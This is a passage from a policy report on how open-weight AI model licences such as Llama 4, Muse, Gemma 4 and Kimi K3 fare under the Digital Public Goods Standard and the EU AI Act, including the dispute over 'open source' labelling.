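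Privacy requirements have become stricter. *DPGA Launches Strengthened Privacy and Data Security Framework for Digital Public Goods* (Taneja, 2025) announced six requirements for all applicants, covering data minimisation, consent, transparency about use, privacy by design, retention and access. Existing digital public goods must answer the same questions at their annual review. A longer annex of good practices, such as formal impact assessments and encryption, is optional.

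These questions suit an ordinary database better than a trained model. For example, one is about how the product deletes personal data. Deleting a patient's row from a table is easy, but removing what a model learned from it may require retraining. An undated working note, onefact's *digital public goods alliance feedback*, contains draft questions written for AI, including whether a system infers sensitive information about people and whether it has "reasonable protection against harmful uses". The second comes closest to the purpose of a RAIL, but it concerns protection built by the developer, whereas a RAIL relies on users' promises to behave well.

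### Example: a health-advice model

Suppose a non-profit has trained a small model that helps community health workers decide when a child with a fever needs to go to hospital. The non-profit planned to use an OpenRAIL licence that bans diagnosis without human oversight, a common clause in RAILs. To qualify under the published rules, it changes the licence on the weights to Apache 2.0 and deals with the risk in the documentation and the product.

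The model card now states that the tool is for trained health workers and that unsupervised diagnosis and advice on newborns are out of scope. The developer publishes test results for each language, including how often the model failed to refer a child with danger signs. Suppose it missed 2% of these cases in one language and 9% in another. The developer adds a rule that sends every child with certain symptoms to hospital, whatever the model recommends, and the app shows no advice until a health worker has confirmed the symptoms. To answer the privacy questions, the developer explains which patient details the app stores and how a clinic can erase them.

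A ministry considering the tool learns much more from this than from a ban. It can see that the model is risky in the second language and delay the launch there. A university can study whether the model is safe to use unsupervised without asking permission, and the ban might have prevented that study. Parents also benefit from the referral rule even if nobody at the clinic has read the licence.

Under Apache 2.0, the non-profit gives up a legal claim against misuse. If a private chain of clinics removes the confirmation step and lets the model diagnose children on its own, the non-profit can no longer accuse it of breaching the licence or ask a platform to take the product down on that ground. Apache 2.0 also does not oblige the chain to pass on the model card, whereas a RAIL would have required it to pass on the ban. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, a danger that several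 interviewees raised about open models in general. Medical regulation still applies to the clinics, but it offers little protection where the regulator is weak.

For this model the exchange is probably worthwhile, because the most likely harm is an honest mistake by an overworked health worker, and tests and safeguards reduce such mistakes. It would be less so for a voice-cloning model, where the main danger is deliberate fraud. That developer can't choose a RAIL under the standard either. If no safeguard can make the design acceptably safe, the developer should not seek a listing, and perhaps should not release the weights.

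### Misuse after release

The 2023 discussion paper distinguishes harms from how developers build a system, such as bias in the training data, from harms caused by what people later do with it. Evidence under the ninth indicator mostly addresses how the system was built. A RAIL addresses later use but gives the developer no way to detect how people use the system. Since the Digital Public Goods Alliance reviews only the design, it would not normally examine the clinics that removed the confirmation step.

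Stinckwich and colleagues criticise the community of practice for rejecting RAILs without proposing another way to govern later use. They recommend that every AI system on the registry have a published map showing how responsibility for incidents, complaints and compensation is divided among the developer, the organisations that deploy the system and the authorities that buy it. High-impact systems would also need a formal way for users to challenge decisions. The alliance has not made such a map part of the minimum evidence.

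Until it does, the organisation that deploys a model is in the best position to control its use. A health ministry can put the ban on unsupervised diagnosis in its contracts with clinics, inspect them and stop paying those that break it. This doesn't affect the model's licence or its eligibility, because the ministry restricts only its own contractors.

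## Company licences such as Llama's and the dispute over openwashing

Meta's licence for Llama, its family of downloadable language models, combines bans on certain uses, like those in a RAIL, with terms that protect Meta's business. The licence is free and lets most governments, universities and start-ups do most of what they want. But three of its terms violate the Open Source Definition, so it fails the Digital Public Goods Standard.

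### The Llama 4 licence, clause by clause

The latest version, Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), took effect on 5 April 2025. It grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, on these conditions:

| Term | What Meta requires | Under the Open Source Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platforms | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Breaks the fifth criterion |
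| Acceptable-use policy | Users must avoid a list of activities | Breaks the sixth criterion |
| Regional exclusion | People and companies based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models | Breaks the fifth criterion |
| Naming | The name of any published AI model built with Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama" | Doubtful |
| Attribution | Distributors include the licence and a notice file, and display "Built with Llama" | Mostly harmless |
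| Lawsuits | Users who sue over infringement by Llama lose their licence | Doubtful |
| Warranty and liability | Users accept the model as it is | Harmless |

Llama's licence requires a company to get Meta's permission if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million users in the month before Meta released the model. Meta can refuse for any reason. A start-up that passes the threshold later keeps its rights, as does anyone who receives Llama inside a finished product. The rule dates from Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. No health ministry is likely to reach the threshold, but the fifth criterion has no exception for clauses that affect only a few rich companies.

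Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the licence incorporates, will affect more applicants. It restricts medical uses less than BLOOM's licence does, because it bans only unlicensed practice. But the dangerous activities it bans include military and nuclear uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. A water utility that wanted to use Llama to help run its pumps would have to drop the idea or ask a lawyer what "operation" covers, even though clean water is one of the Sustainable Development Goals. The policy also bans deliberately circumventing safety measures. Read literally, that could stop a university from testing how easily someone can remove them.

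The regional exclusion is in the last lines of the same policy. It covers both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, because both accept images as well as text. A company in Nairobi may modify Llama 4 and publish the result, but its partner in Lisbon may only use a finished product that contains it. The policy mentions individuals and companies, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a European public agency.

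Attribution is a smaller problem, since Apache 2.0 also requires distributors to keep notices, and the Open Source Initiative has approved at least one licence, the Common Public Attribution License, that requires a visible credit. The naming rule is stranger because Meta requires modified versions to use the Llama name, whereas the Open Source Definition allows an author to require a different one. The rule also applies to models that contain none of Llama's weights if their developers trained them on text that Llama generated.

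The clause on lawsuits resembles the contentious one in OpenMDW, but Meta also requires users to indemnify it against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the model. The indemnity may not affect openness, but some public bodies cannot lawfully accept such open-ended liability, so it makes sense for a ministry's lawyers to review it before the clause about 700 million users.

Llama 4 would fail the standard even under Apache 2.0, because its training data is not open. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta describes the data only by broad category: public material, licensed material, and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Meta could hardly publish those conversations without breaking the standard's privacy requirements.

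### What Meta, Google and Moonshot do now

Meta has released its newer models, called Muse, on three different sets of terms. It released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In October it published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under a new company licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta has kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

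Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, explains that developers pay nothing to adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software. A company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Products must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta bans military and critical-infrastructure uses. The revenue limit breaks the fifth criterion and the bans break the sixth, so the licence fails for much the same reasons as Llama's. The limit is aimed at cloud companies that might compete with Meta's own service, and it will apply to far more of them than Llama's threshold of 700 million users.

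Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had set a similar limit three months earlier. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) describes how the company's terms tightened. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The K3 licence requires any company that offers models as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in 12 months. The limit counts all the group's revenue, so a large telecoms company with a tiny hosting business needs Moonshot's agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. Moonshot AI's later *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists another custom licence, named after the model.

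Google, by contrast, adopted Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, the version of its open-weight model family released in April 2026. It had released earlier versions of Gemma under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses.

| Model | Licence on the weights | Would the terms on the weights pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | No |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | No |
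| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own licence | No |

These verdicts cover only the weights, judged against the published rules. None of the five models would qualify as a whole, because none comes with its full training data. The licence still matters to anyone who wants to build on one of them, since a team that can write the missing documentation or code itself still can't change Meta's terms.

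### A public agency that fine-tunes Llama

Suppose a labour ministry in Ghana fine-tunes Llama 4 on 20,000 questions and answers about employment rights. It releases this dataset under CC BY and all its own code under MIT, uploads the new weights to Hugging Face with an MIT licence file, and applies to the alliance. The analysis that follows is an inference from the published rules and the Llama licence, not a decision by the alliance.

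The code and the new dataset pass, but the MIT file on the weights is a mistake. Under the Llama licence, the ministry owns its modifications but not Meta's rights in the original model. Anyone who downloads the fine-tuned weights is still bound by Meta's terms, and Meta tells developers who fine-tune Llama for additional languages to comply with its licence and use policy. The ministry has to include the licence, show the "Built with Llama" label and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. A trade union that reuses the model to advise workers must also check whether this counts as unlicensed legal practice, which it will not know to do if it relies on the MIT file.

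Publishing only an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to the original weights, does not help much. The ministry has a better case for choosing the adapter's licence, because the file contains little or nothing that belongs to Meta. But the adapter does nothing without Llama 4, and it fits only a model with the same internal dimensions.

Under the fourth indicator, platform independence, the ministry would have to show that an open model can replace Llama without significant changes. It cannot reuse its adapter with Olmo 3 and would have to train a new one, which a reviewer could reasonably call a significant change.

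The ministry has a better chance if it instead submits the software around the model: the website, the search over legal texts and the code that sends questions to a model. If that software can use any of several models through a common interface, Llama becomes optional. The ministry could show this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the same 20,000 examples, publishing the instructions and reporting both models' scores on the same test questions. If Llama answered 88% correctly and Olmo 85%, the ministry would have a good case that Llama is replaceable. If Olmo managed only 55%, the software would run but the service would not be much use, and how the alliance would treat that is unclear. After this work, the ministry might decide to drop Llama altogether.

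### The argument over the words "open source"

Since Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has objected to Meta's use of the term "open source". In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed wider access to powerful AI but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". A year later, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objected that the Llama 3 licences deny users the freedom to use the model for any purpose, discriminate against some users and restrict fields of endeavour. The OSI calls Meta's labelling "open washing" and says that the Free Software Foundation reached a similar verdict on Llama 3.1.

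The Initiative objects that Meta excludes everyone in the European Union from using the model. This overstates the exclusion, at least for Llama 4, whose policy denies them only the rights to multimodal models and still lets them use other people's products that contain those models. The rest of the Initiative's complaint does not depend on this detail.

Meta has mostly answered by defending the benefits of access. When it released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with new technology. In August 2026 he published an essay on American open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Meta's commitment to open source is critical to challenging Chinese models. These points may be right and explain why Meta releases weights, but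 they don't justify calling its licence open source.

Meta came closer to a direct reply in October 2024, when the Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition. The company told The Verge that it disagreed with the definition and that no single definition of open-source AI exists, because older ones do not capture the complexity of current models. This is a fair objection to the new definition, which software lawyers also dispute, but it does not address the complaint about Llama. The Initiative bases that complaint on the older Open Source Definition and says that nobody needs the new one to judge Llama. The complexity of current models does not affect the complaint, because a ban on certain users is the same restriction for a language model as for a database.

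Meta has since chosen its words more carefully. It calls Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model, as Moonshot does with Kimi, although "Open" remains in the product's name. After Muse Glimmer's release in August, the dispute shifted from the licence to the parts Meta had not released. Hugging Face called Glimmer "open source". Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes a more cautious assessment by Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, an industry body for open technology. Brock accepts that Glimmer, unlike Llama, has a true open-source licence, but she does not consider the model fully open source, because Meta released only the weights.

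Audits suggest that this practice is industry-wide. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, assessed more than 45 generative AI systems in a 2024 paper, *Rethinking open source generative AI*. They scored each system on 14 aspects of openness, from training data and documentation to licensing and means of access. Many systems that their developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many developers withheld information about their training and fine-tuning data.

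The two researchers' work continues in the online OSAI Index. Its *Llama 4* entry records that the model has no datasheet for its training data and uses a licence that the Initiative does not recognise. The index also assesses whether approved licences cover the whole project, including every data source and the training code, which is close to the alliance's test. It is a good place to look up a model before reading its licence. An overall ranking is less useful for the standard, because the index also covers matters such as software packaging, and a missing package matters far less than missing data.

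### What the label is worth in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a model counts as open source affects its provider's legal obligations. Providers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The Act exempts them from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

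In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it restricts use above a certain number of users or permits only research or non-commercial use. The guidelines do allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk. Under this interpretation, the 700-million-user clause alone disqualifies Llama 4. The separate agreement that Meta requires from large hosting companies probably disqualifies Muse Spark Open too.

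The European test is therefore more lenient than the alliance's in two ways. It might allow a narrow ban on dangerous uses, and it lets developers keep training data private. Muse Glimmer's licence meets the European condition, yet the alliance could not list the model. A model described as "open source under the AI Act" may still be far from qualifying as a digital public good.

### One high bar or degrees of openness

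The audits are also relevant to a disagreement between the alliance and some of its partners. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that openness has several components and comes in degrees, and warned against judging it by a single feature such as the licence. Stinckwich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the United Nations University study. They reviewed policy, legal and technical documents, interviewed 21 experts, and then surveyed 37 people to see whether the interview themes held more widely. Their participants consistently treated openness as a spectrum across code, weights, data and documentation. A developer can also release a system in stages, so that some of it becomes open later.

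Survey respondents also saw "open" and "public good" as distinct ideas, with privacy and safeguards linking the two. Respondents in countries less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local languages and training.

The survey's 37 responses are too few to support detailed conclusions. The study reports correlations between respondents' ratings of different attributes, but in a random sample of this size, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6. Comparisons between regions or sectors rely on even fewer people. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments exist than of how many people hold them. Even a perfect survey would show only what experts think openness means, which does not settle what a UN-endorsed registry should require.

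The study proposes that the alliance use the Model Openness Framework as a common vocabulary for describing how open a system is, without treating it as a pass-or-fail test. It also proposes a "data stewardship pathway", which would let a system trained on sensitive data qualify if outsiders had governed access to that data. For example, a hospital network might let approved researchers examine its scans on a secure computer without taking copies.

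Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied for the Secretariat on 23 June 2026. They also use the framework, but they require systems to meet its most demanding class, Open Science, which includes open training data. They hold that a system either is or is not a digital public good, and they defend the open-data rule with Nordhaug's arguments. Mirón Torres had taken part in the study's consultations and welcomed its aims.

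Some of the dispute is only apparent, because openness can come in degrees and still have a pass mark. Water purity also comes in degrees, and health authorities still set a limit for drinking water. A single pass mark also protects against openwashing, since a company that can call its model "partly open" will usually advertise it as "open". Llama's history makes the alliance's caution reasonable.

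But a standard that almost no model meets gives buyers little help. A ministry choosing among DeepSeek, Llama and a closed commercial service learns only that none is a digital public good, although DeepSeek has an MIT licence, Llama's licence bans some uses and the closed service does not release its weights. The alliance could publish each applicant's class under the framework next to the verdict without relaxing the standard. That would adopt the study's first proposal with little extra work.

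The G7 governments have also leaned towards treating openness as a matter of degree. According to Gimpel and Mirón Torres, the G7's 2026 vision of openness in AI describes the elements that determine different levels of openness. They take this as a sign that no global consensus exists.

Whether to accept governed data access is the harder question, because it would change who qualifies. A secure room lets researchers check the data for bias and errors, which serves the do-no-harm requirement. It does less for platform independence, because another country could rebuild the model only if the hospital network agreed, and the network could later withdraw its consent. The case for an exception is therefore strongest when nobody could lawfully publish the data and an independent body applies the same access rules to all applicants. A company that merely prefers to keep its data private does not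 meet the first condition.

The Secretariat still wants better tools for data governance before it considers a change. Through its existing Maturity Framework, it asks projects to explain how they govern themselves and accept contributions, but the framework does not cover closed or gated data. The June reply did not specify which tools would be good enough, so a hospital network could not tell from it what it would have to build.
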